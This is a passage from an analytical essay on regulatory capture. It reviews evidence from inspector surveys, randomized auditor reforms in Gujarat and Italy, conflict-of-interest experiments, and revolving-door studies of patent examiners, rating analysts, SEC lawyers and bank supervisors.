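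### Attitudes and enforcement

Researchers have looked for captured attitudes by asking officials about themselves. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) used data from Australian nursing-home inspectors and found that capture comprised three separate attitudes: identification with the industry, sympathy with homes' particular problems in meeting the standards, and a lack of toughness about enforcement. An inspector might, for instance, sympathise with an understaffed home and still want to penalise it.

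Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Hoping to move to an industry job predicted identification with the industry and sympathy for it, but having come from one did not. That hope could be a cause or an effect of these attitudes, because people who already like an industry are more likely to want to work in it.

Makkai and Braithwaite then looked at how toughly the inspectors enforced the rules. Neither the captured attitudes nor the revolving-door variables explained much of the variation. This result is awkward for the theory of cultural capture, since it means an official can share an industry's outlook and still treat it much as her colleagues do. The finding may not carry over to banking. Nursing-home inspectors check homes against existing standards, while a supervisor faced with a new financial product may have no standard to apply, so her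 sympathies may have more influence.

Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency over time. An agency could therefore soften through turnover alone, as the safety board did when its strictest member retired. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on an official's situation than on her background, and they called restricting movement between the agency and the industry a flawed policy.

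A later study, *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014), did find a weak link between background and performance. Veltrop and de Haan sent an anonymous survey to all the financial supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch markets authority, and analysed 254 responses. Respondents had spent an average of 4.9 years in the financial industry before becoming supervisors.

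They measured identification with finance by asking supervisors how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with six statements, including one that criticism of the financial sector feels like a personal insult. The average was 3.2, below the midpoint of 4, so the typical supervisor did not identify strongly with finance. Similar questions about identification with the supervisory profession gave an average of 4.5. To measure performance, they asked each supervisor to estimate how their boss would rate their work, and the average estimate was 6.1 out of 7.

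Supervisors with more years in finance identified with it more, and supervisors who identified with it more gave themselves lower ratings, other things equal. Veltrop and de Haan express these relationships in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ from the average. An extra standard deviation of industry experience, about 6.4 years, went with 0.18 of a standard deviation more identification. An extra standard deviation of identification went with performance 0.17 lower. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect of experience that runs through identification:

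0.18 × (−0.17) ≈ −0.03

On the seven-point performance scale, that is a loss of about 0.02 of a point.

Identification with finance mattered much more among supervisors who felt little attachment to their own profession. For those one standard deviation below average in professional identity, an extra standard deviation of identification with finance was associated with performance about 0.37 lower. For those one standard deviation above average, the difference was only about 0.03. Veltrop and de Haan therefore suggest that agencies strengthen supervisors' professional identity instead of trying to keep them away from bankers.

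These results need some caution because identification with finance had almost no correlation with performance before adjustment (−0.05). Supervisors who identified with finance also tended to identify with their profession, which was associated with higher ratings. The negative relationship appears when one compares supervisors who identified with their profession to a similar degree.

The performance measure is a bigger problem. Its questions covered whether supervisors completed their duties and met the requirements of their job, and the answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with the formal yearly evaluations that respondents reported. Veltrop and de Haan describe supervisors from the industry as more lenient, but they did not measure leniency. In a thoroughly captured agency, a supervisor who never upset a bank might get the best rating from the boss.

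Longer-serving supervisors also identified with finance slightly more, by 0.14 of a standard deviation in the regression. Veltrop and de Haan nevertheless write that time at the agency had no effect, and they therefore doubt the value of rotating staff. A single survey cannot show whether years of contact with banks changed these supervisors or whether colleagues who disliked the industry had left, as the tougher Australian inspectors tended to do.

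### Why supervisors defer

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim to find out what the bank should learn from the financial crisis. Beim was a professor at Columbia Business School who had spent most of his earlier career as an investment banker. He worked on the question over the summer with eight of the New York Fed's senior vice presidents. Dudley had asked for complete candour and the report was confidential, but the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis later obtained it and published it online.

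In *Testimony of David O. Beim*, Beim (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that the group had found supervisors showed "excessive deference to banks", and so looked less aggressively for problems and followed them up less forcefully. Fear of speaking up was a very frequent theme. The group found no evidence that the New York Fed was putting the banks' interests ahead of the public's.

Beim calls this timidity the "weak form" of capture, meaning lax enforcement of rules that companies dislike. Carpenter and Moss instead use "weak capture" for regulation that still does more good than harm. Beim did not try to weigh the two.

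His evidence comes from a few senior insiders looking back on a disaster, and he has no other agency for comparison. One strength is that the insiders had little reason to exaggerate their own institution's failings. But they also described officers as intensely deferential to their superiors, "similar to an army", so an examiner who keeps quiet about a bank may be afraid of her boss and have no particular regard for the bank.

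ProMarket treats the report as an example of cultural influence, on the grounds that none of the supervisors seemed to act out of material self-interest. But Beim told the senators he believed that all bright mid-career regulators had some hope of a good job with a company they regulated, and he mentioned that one of the eight vice presidents had since joined GE Capital, a large finance company. He did not show that this hope had affected any decision.

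Beim also thought that supervisors avoided confrontation because they needed bankers to explain the strategy behind their figures. Around 1980, when he ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, he spent several hours teaching a team from the New York Fed about swaps, then a new kind of derivative. The officials' understanding was still elementary compared with that of the bankers who traded swaps full time. A supervisor in that position has a practical reason to stay on good terms with a bank, whatever she thinks of bankers. Hopes of a job at a bank, dependence on bankers for information, and cultural capture would all produce the deference that Beim heard about.

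### Telling cultural capture from persuasion

Officials may also agree with an industry because its arguments are good, or because they already held similar views when they took the job. Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes this problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. Regulatory decisions usually have more causes than were needed to produce them, and it is hard to find data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Even the late-fee case is ambiguous, since the Comptroller's lawyers may simply have read the statute that way. The crisis does not prove that earlier policies were unreasonable, because a sensible gamble can turn out badly.

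Kwak thinks documents occasionally reveal cultural capture. In his example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission was deciding whom to charge over Abacus, a mortgage investment Goldman Sachs had sold. The head of the investigating team wrote an email about "good people who have done one bad thing". James Kidney, a veteran lawyer who wanted to pursue senior executives, warned his colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people behind such investments. The email is fairly good evidence of sympathy. But Kwak says he cannot judge whether the Commission would have won the broader case, and if it would have lost, a lawyer with no sympathy for bankers might have made the same decision.

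To separate cultural capture from persuasion, a study would have to change who makes an argument without changing the argument. Suppose an agency gives 200 examiners the same request to relax a capital rule. On 100 copies, assigned at random, the request carries a famous bank's name, and on the rest it carries the name of an obscure bank with the same size and record. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second approve, the quality of the argument cannot explain the gap of 20 percentage points. A general belief in light regulation cannot explain it either, because random assignment would have spread that belief about evenly across both groups. The two banks would also have to be equally well informed, because it is reasonable to give more weight to a source that knows more.

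Following officials over time would also help distinguish cultural capture from ideology and persuasion. An official guided by ideology should hold her views before she meets anyone from the industry, and apply them to industries where she knows nobody. An official persuaded by arguments should become less sure of her views when the evidence turns against those arguments. If cultural capture is the cause, an official's views should shift after she starts working alongside people from the industry, and shift more than those of colleagues assigned elsewhere by chance, even if they all read the same evidence.

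In 2005 Raghuram Rajan told the Jackson Hole conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. Donald Kohn, then a Fed governor, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, criticised him strongly, and Fed policy did not change. Rajan was a leading finance scholar, so deference to academic status alone cannot explain the criticism. His critics may have been defending an outlook they shared with the banks, or they may have found his argument weak.

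Asking officials would not settle whether they were convinced by an industry's arguments or had absorbed its outlook. Officials who have absorbed the outlook experience it as their own judgement, so both groups will say that the arguments convinced them. Anonymity, as in the Dutch survey, makes it easier to admit a bias but does not help people notice one, and laboratory experiments suggest that they often fail to. Even if an inspector describes her sympathies accurately, the Australian results suggest that they are a poor guide to what she will do when she finds a violation.

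## Experiments on people who depend on those they judge

Experiments can show how an official's decisions would change if she stopped depending on the people she judged. The Australian and Dutch surveys could not, because they covered supervisors in the jobs they already held. In an experiment, researchers change who chooses the judge, who pays her or whose side she works for, and compare her verdicts with those of people whose situation stayed the same.

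### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Under the rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

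Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put 233 of these, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
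3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, engineers made surprise visits to a sample of these plants too.

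Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of readings for particles in chimney smoke were within the legal limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the engineers' readings, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in the band just below it. This ruled out two innocent explanations for the clustering in the auditors' reports, that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply or that a captured regulator had set a limit most plants could narrowly meet.

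Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they too reported more violations at the plants they had not chosen, so the change did not come just from more honest auditors volunteering for the new scheme. The experiment is much stronger evidence than Makkai and Braithwaite's survey for their conclusion that an inspector's situation matters more than her background.

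The plants responded less evenly. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cleaned up, and they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. The average also depends on a few very dirty plants. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated fall, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

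Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so their experiment doesn't show which one made the auditors more honest. The surprise checks alone could have produced the results, as could the random assignment of auditors. The sample was too small to test each rule separately, and some might fail alone, because a flat fee does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, as does random assignment if the fee won't cover the measurements.

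Duflo and colleagues suggest that engineers' checks and accuracy pay each helped, but leave open how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. Auditors at plants under the new rules already reported more pollution in the first year, and their reported readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. At plants under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after an engineer had recently checked one of their clients. The researchers are cautious about both patterns, which did not come from random assignment. The regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes.

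### Random auditors for Italian towns

A reform in Italy came closer to changing only how auditors were chosen. Mayors used to pick the professionals who reviewed their towns' budgets. In August 2011 the government replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when the sitting auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Those end dates had nothing to do with the reform, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that had switched with towns still waiting to do so.

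Before the reform, 57% of auditors got a second term and 31% lived in the town they audited. Afterwards both figures were about 1% or less. Towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. The money came from property tax revenue, which rose by more than 20% because towns taxed more property, without raising rates. Vannutelli thinks mayors tolerated some tax evasion for political reasons until a stricter auditor made this harder.

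The gains were larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed than where the auditor was no longer eligible. They were also larger where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. The first pattern suggests that auditors had been protecting their jobs, and the second suggests that social ties had mattered, so both economic and cultural capture may have occurred.

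These outcomes measure what the national government wanted from towns and do not directly show that the audits became more accurate. The reform also brought in almost 14,000 new auditors, and in small towns most of the improvement came where the draw produced a newcomer. But large towns, which could draw only experienced auditors, also improved. In a later summary, Vannutelli reports that the effects increased with auditors' expertise and suggests a possible trade-off between bias and information. A guardian body that excluded everyone with ties to an industry might lose some of this benefit, because it would shut out the people who understood the industry best.

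### Judgements that follow the client

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known their figures were false, whereas members of a safety committee may sincerely believe what they sign. Laboratory experiments are a better way to test whether dependence can change a sincere judgement.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, five accounting problems that the rules did not settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an investor who might buy into it. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

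The auditors had little reason to favour the company, because the cases were hypothetical. They were also on their guard against bias, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Even so, a sentence about who had hired them affected their judgments. The experiment does not show which group was closer to the right answer, and the investor's auditors may have been too harsh.

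These auditors had no financial incentive to be accurate. Moore and colleagues added one in a second experiment, with 112 people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers. In each group of four, two people played the buyer and seller of a company, and the other two acted as their agents. Each agent first gave advice that both sides could see. The agents then wrote private valuations for the experimenter, and earned an extra $3 if these came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although all had read the same report.

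The agents realised that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. The small reward for accuracy did not remove the bias, perhaps because the agents no longer knew what an impartial valuation would be. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often don't notice how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

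The kind of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. Agents on a flat fee were biased towards their clients about as much as agents who shared in the client's gains or hoped for more business. In a third experiment, agents who had spent a few minutes getting to know their clients were not significantly more biased than the others. Neither result is strong evidence that money and friendship don't matter, because each experiment spread 56 agents over six conditions, and about nine per condition is too few to detect a moderate effect.

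The agents had also just argued for a price in front of their clients, and may have given a similar one in private to stay consistent. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but expect working professionals to feel the same pressure more strongly. An inspector who only judges doesn't normally start by arguing the industry's case, so the finding probably applies best to bodies that both help a company and judge it, as Italy's municipal auditors do.

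### Small gifts at someone else's expense

In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) had students in Munich choose between two sellers' products on behalf of a client. Each product was a lottery that paid the client one of two amounts with equal chance. The student earned 20 tokens a round whichever product she chose. One of the sellers received a token, which he could keep or give to the student, who would then get two. He decided before either seller knew what the products would pay, so a gift revealed nothing about his product. The players were anonymous and changed partners every round, so a gift could not build a lasting relationship either.

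Students chose this seller's product 34% of the time when gifts were impossible, 68% of the time after he gave a gift, and 21% of the time when he kept the token. In some rounds his product was so much worse that no sensible buyer would want it, yet almost half of students chose it after a gift, compared with fewer than 10% when gifts were impossible. Students who were buying for themselves responded less to gifts, and not at all when the giver's product was much worse. An official's decision is more like buying for someone else, because most of the harm from a favour falls on the public.

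The students knew what the gifts were for. They also estimated quite accurately how often they had chosen what the client wanted, though they thought gifts affected other people more than themselves. They differed in this from the agents who valued the company, perhaps because the better lottery was usually obvious, while the value of a company is a matter of judgement. A clear standard may help people notice that they are doing a favour without stopping them from doing it.

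Malmendier and Schmidt also tested some remedies. Telling the client about the gift and the student's choice had almost no effect. A gift three times as large worked less well, with students choosing the giver's product 50% of the time. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that people expect a seller to pass on a larger gift and so feel less grateful for it. The gift had less effect if the client shared his profits with the student, but clients offered to do this in only 30% of cases. The gift had its largest effect when a client could have offered to share profits but didn't.

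These results come from a working paper with 356 students. The published study had 740, according to *You owe me*, Romagnoli's (2017) summary for the American Economic Association. Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) are a little more careful in the published abstract, concluding that disclosure and size limits "may be ineffective". The two-token gift was also a tenth of the student's wage for the round, and she received it just before making her choice, so a single lunch months before a licensing decision might have much less effect.

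### When disclosure backfires

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed that disclosure can make biased advice worse. People generally did not discount the advice enough even when they knew about the adviser's interest, and disclosure could lead the adviser to exaggerate more. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two possible reasons for this exaggeration. An adviser who has given fair warning may feel entitled to push her own interest, which psychologists call moral licensing. She may also exaggerate to offset the discounting she expects from the listener.

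In a hypothetical example, a jar holds $20 in coins, and an adviser profits if her client overestimates its value. If she doesn't disclose this interest, she says $24, and the client subtracts $1 and guesses $23. If she does disclose it, she says $28, and the client subtracts $3 and guesses $25. Disclosure makes the client more sceptical, but his error grows from $3 to $5. It helps him only if it increases his discount by more than it increases her exaggeration.

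Later experiments disagree about how often this happens. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that feedback, sanctions or social norms reduced the harm in some of them, but argue that experiments with good results often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he is defending his own finding, but a sincere regulator is certainly harder to see through than a deliberate liar. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They still warn that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

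Most guardian bodies have no such competition. Many also make decisions instead of giving advice, and people can't discount a decision the way they can discount advice. If a committee allows a plant to restart, a neighbour who learns that two members own shares in the plant faces the same danger as before. Disclosure would protect her only if it led to further action, such as those members standing aside or a court reopening the decision.

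### From short tasks to a standing committee

The sessions in Munich lasted about an hour, and students earned about €12.50 on average. A committee member has far more at stake, but this could make her more lenient or more strict, since she might lose her post for being strict or her reputation for being lax. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their experiments risked punishment for fraud. They doubt that such risks cancel out the bias, because an auditor would face an unhappy client at once, while a lawsuit is distant and unlikely.

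Malmendier and Schmidt changed partners every round so that no one could hope for future favours. A committee member who meets the same managers for years has that hope as well as any sense of obligation, so gifts probably have more influence in a long relationship than they did in the laboratory. But her colleagues have years to notice if she always sides with the managers, whereas the students chose alone. The Italian evidence is the most relevant because it covers whole three-year terms in which auditors gave advice as well as checking the books. The improvement lasted throughout the term, but Vannutelli could not follow it further because every town in the study had switched by 2015 and new accounting rules arrived in 2016. In 2019 large towns regained the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

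Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable judges. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment, and Italy had thousands of auditors. An AI developer that chose and paid its own outside evaluators would give them much the same incentive as a Gujarat plant gave its auditor. But a regulator could assign evaluators at random only if there were enough qualified ones.

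Paying for accuracy is even harder to copy. In Gujarat an engineer could measure the same chimney again two weeks later, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of a rare disaster that way. Suppose a committee puts the risk of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 a year when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without an accident would be about 99% if the committee were right, and it is still about 90% at the true risk. A committee that badly underestimated the danger would therefore usually still receive a bonus for a good record. Outsiders can still check the facts behind an estimate, such as whether the operator tested a valve, and a second panel can assess the same file without seeing the first panel's answer.

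## What career records show about the revolving door

The students in Munich knew no seller would offer them a job, but many officials spend years dealing with firms that might. Researchers can study these officials by matching their decisions in office with the jobs they took afterwards. The records cover real careers and large sums of money, but the later jobs were not randomly assigned.

Two accounts of the revolving door make opposite predictions about career records. In one, officials trade favours for jobs, so the records should show that those who left for industry had been lenient, especially towards the firms that hired them. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that such a trade is harder to expose than a bribe because it needs no explicit agreement.

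The regulatory schooling hypothesis predicts that officials who want private jobs will master the rules and enforce them strictly to show their skill, because firms hire officials for their knowledge of the rules. Posner raised this possibility in 1974. The public could still lose, because officials who profit from knowing the rules have a reason to make them complicated. Brezis and Cariolle (2019), in *The revolving door, state connections, and inequality of influence*, use the term "bureaucratic capital" for an official's inside knowledge of over-complex rules and contacts in government. They tracked moves between public office and the 20 biggest diversified banks in the United States, and found that the top fifth of banks by revenue accounted for about 80% of the moves. So the revolving door could favour large firms over small ones even if no official was lenient.

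### Why a raw link proves neither account

Bien and Prasad counted where reviewers of cancer drugs went after leaving the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Such a count measures how common the move to industry is, but not whether the people who moved had been lenient or strict, so it cannot show which of the two accounts is right.

Adding officials' decisions to their career records helps less than one might expect. Suppose a patent examiner applies the same standard to everyone, and 80% of battery applications meet it but only 40% of software applications do. A law firm that specialises in batteries sends her 100 battery applications, and she grants 80. Other firms send her 50 battery applications and 150 software applications. She grants 40 of the battery applications and 60 of the software applications, which is half of the total. Later she joins the battery firm because she knows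 batteries.

Her record shows that she granted 80% of her future employer's applications and 50% of everyone else's, although she favoured nobody. A comparison of battery applications alone would show no gap. The mix of applications can also produce false evidence for regulatory schooling. If she had joined a software firm that sent her 100 software applications, while other firms sent 150 for batteries and 50 for software, she would have granted 40% of her future employer's applications and 70% of the rest.

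Specialisation is not the only reason career records can mislead. An examiner might admire a company, and for that reason both approve its applications and want to work there. She might receive several excellent applications from a firm, conclude that it is a good place to work, and apply for a job there. Talent can mislead in the other direction, since able officials may be both tougher in office and more likely to be hired afterwards, even if hope of a job never affected their work.

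### Patent examiners

The best evidence for favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners often leave to join the law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 with the later employers of the examiners who decided them. The office granted 63% of these applications. Examiners who later went into private practice handled about 7% of the applications.

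The way the office assigns applications helps with the specialisation problem. It sends each application to a narrow unit (one unit handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives), which then allocates it among its examiners more or less at random. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also allow for how generous each examiner was and how successful each law firm was in general. The remaining question is whether an examiner treated her future employer better than her own habits and the firm's usual record would predict.

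Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted patents to firms that later hired them between 8.5 and 11.9 percentage points more often than to other firms, depending on the controls. Since an examiner cannot be sure who will hire her, they also looked at other firms in the eventual employer's ZIP code. Examiners granted patents to these firms about 5 percentage points more often.

Neighbouring law firms may share a speciality, so I would not put much weight on that result alone. It is harder to explain through specialisation why the gap in favour of future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong private-sector job growth but 7.4 in weak years. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office did not, which makes simple loyalty to a home region a less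 likely explanation.

The favoured patents also seem to be of lower quality. Later patents cited them 21–27% less often than others, and citations are a common but rough measure of quality. Examiners normally made applicants narrow their claims by adding qualifying words, on average about 65 to the shortest independent claim. When the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner, applicants added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words.

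Yet patents that these same examiners granted to other firms received roughly 6–9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. These examiners may have been better than average except when a possible employer was involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to draw strong conclusions from that comparison, and they stress that their data don't imply explicit deals. An examiner might just avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job.

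### Credit-rating analysts

Credit-rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts are in a similar position to regulators because they judge borrowers and banks that may later employ them. Their ratings are also unusually easy to check, because other agencies often rate the same borrower and it eventually becomes clear whether a security was as safe as its rating implied.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated, and compared their agencies' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Suppose two agencies both rate a company 5 on a scale where higher is better. As one agency's analyst gets closer to leaving for that company, her agency's rating rises to 6 while the other agency's stays at 5. An improvement in the company's finances should have raised both ratings, so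 the extra point is a sign of inflation. The comparison also accounts for analysts who specialise in companies that are easy to approve, because those companies are easy for both agencies.

Cornaggia and colleagues found that departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but found no evidence that they inflated other companies' ratings. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the companies' credit quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings, which they call modest. An analyst who sincerely thought too well of one company could produce the same pattern and mislead investors just as much.

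In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion about analysts at one agency, Moody's. She followed 245 analysts who issued 24,406 ratings of securitised debt, such as mortgage-backed bonds, between 2000 and 2009. Of them, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that underwrote deals Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated personally. Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected a rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts could not protect their own records.

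Banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than others rating similar products at the same time was 5.5 percentage points, or 78%, more likely to move to a prestigious underwriting bank. This could simply mean that banks hired talented people. To test whether the prospect of a bank job also made analysts work harder, Kempf looked at changes in an analyst's chances that had little to do with her own ability, including swings in banks' hiring and the departure of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated other products. Both methods suggest that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38 to 44%. The estimates depend on the assumption that a hiring boom or a colleague's departure affects accuracy only by changing an analyst's job prospects.

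Kempf also found signs of favours. Optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's job prospects in general, but rating a bank's deal optimistically made that bank more likely to hire the analyst. According to ProMarket, departing analysts became less accurate about their future employers' securities in their last year at Moody's.

Kempf compared analysts with others at the same agency, so her measure would miss any leniency they all shared. An analyst could outperform her colleagues in 2006 and still give mortgage bonds ratings that were much too high. The same limit applies to any study that compares officials who left with officials who stayed, because some who stayed may have hoped for the same jobs.

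### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes companies to court for misstating their accounts, and its lawyers often move to the law firms that defend such companies. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 31% had left for private law firms, 11% for other employers, and 58% were still at the SEC.

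The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. They did not count whether the SEC won or settled, because 93% of cases ended in a settlement and a settlement could be harsh or soft. In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined private firms had obtained more than their colleagues. The two groups did not differ on the other two measures.

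The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers whose future firm was at the median for this kind of work with lawyers whose firm was at the 75th percentile. The second group's cases had 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. If lawyers were trading favours for jobs, this group should have been the most lenient.

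Talent could explain part of this, although the researchers controlled for elite law degrees and experience, and they note that talent should have made every departing lawyer look tough, whichever firm she joined. I think the distinction between talent and effort matters for anyone considering a ban on such moves, though the researchers say it is not necessarily relevant to policy. If hope of a job makes lawyers work harder, a ban removes that motive. If talented lawyers are tougher anyway and leave sooner, a ban might keep them at the SEC for longer, or stop them from joining.

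Some of the results do look like favours. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms were less tough on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC staff. In those cases, contacts may be worth more than a reputation for toughness. In a smaller set of data, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor softer than the rest.

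A more serious gap is that the study begins only after the SEC has filed a case. A lawyer who wanted to help a company could do more by never charging it, the kind of hidden decision that worried Engstrom. The SEC does not publish a list of the people it investigated but did not charge. As an indirect check, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy press coverage, where lawyers would have found it hard not to file, and found no sign that they chose more lenient charges instead. The New York Times quoted Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, who accepted the findings but said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

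ProMarket reports that SEC lawyers hardly ever move to firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, although lawyers do move between government and private enforcement in fields such as environmental and civil rights law. Suing for investors uses similar skills to defence work and can pay about as well, so skill alone probably doesn't explain why defence firms hire SEC lawyers. These firms deal with the SEC constantly and may be paying partly for contacts and for knowledge of how its staff think.

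Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. That seems fair on whether the revolving door weakens the SEC as a whole, but the evidence favours the schooling explanation for accounting cases already in court.

### Bank supervisors

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for an American bank regulator and studied their job moves between 1988 and 2013. They reasoned that if banks rewarded leniency, few supervisors would leave for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks paid for expertise, people would enter regulation at such times to learn the new rules, and others would leave for private jobs that paid for what they had learned.

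When an agency's enforcement in a state was one standard deviation higher, the share of the sample entering regulation in a year was about 1.7 percentage points higher, and the share leaving for private jobs was about 0.3 points higher. This fits the schooling explanation better than the favours explanation, but it is a weak test, and Lucca and colleagues call it "admittedly naïve". Agencies recruit more people and issue more orders when banks are in trouble, so hiring and enforcement could rise together without anyone planning a career around the rules. The data also don't record individual decisions, so a few supervisors could have done favours for banks without visibly changing the totals.

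In the CVs, the median stay for bank supervisors was six years, and those with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than others. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for more than three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Supervisors also left for private jobs more often in good economic times. Patent examiners were most lenient when private employers were hiring. If bank supervisors behave the same way, they would be most tempted to be lenient during booms, when banks may be taking on the risks that later cause trouble.

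#### Two examiners for the same bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses a better way to compare supervisors. Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule does not depend on a bank's condition, so neither group should systematically inspect it when it is in worse shape. Both groups apply the same rules and score the bank from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk.

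Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades at these banks, and 69% of the downgrades to a score of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. Banks responded to federal inspections by holding more capital and admitting to more bad loans. Most of the banks were small, and all had scored 1 or 2 at their previous inspection, so federal and state examiners were disagreeing about banks that both had considered fairly sound.

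The revolving door does not seem to explain why state regulators were more lenient. Using CVs, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the share of each state's examiners who later found jobs in finance, and found that it was lower in the lenient states. They take this as evidence that examiners were not doing favours for future employers, and that lenient states had less able examiners. It is hard to draw both conclusions confidently from one figure, since a low share might also mean that local banks were in trouble and not hiring, which is when state examiners were most lenient.

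Of the factors tested, concern for the local economy had the largest effect. A one-standard-deviation rise in state unemployment widened the gap between state and federal examiners by about 50%. A state examiner who goes easy on a bank for fear that closing it will cost jobs gives it more time to hide its losses, even if the examiner is neither corrupt nor fond of bankers. States that spent more on training examiners, or had more experienced ones, were closer to the federal standard.

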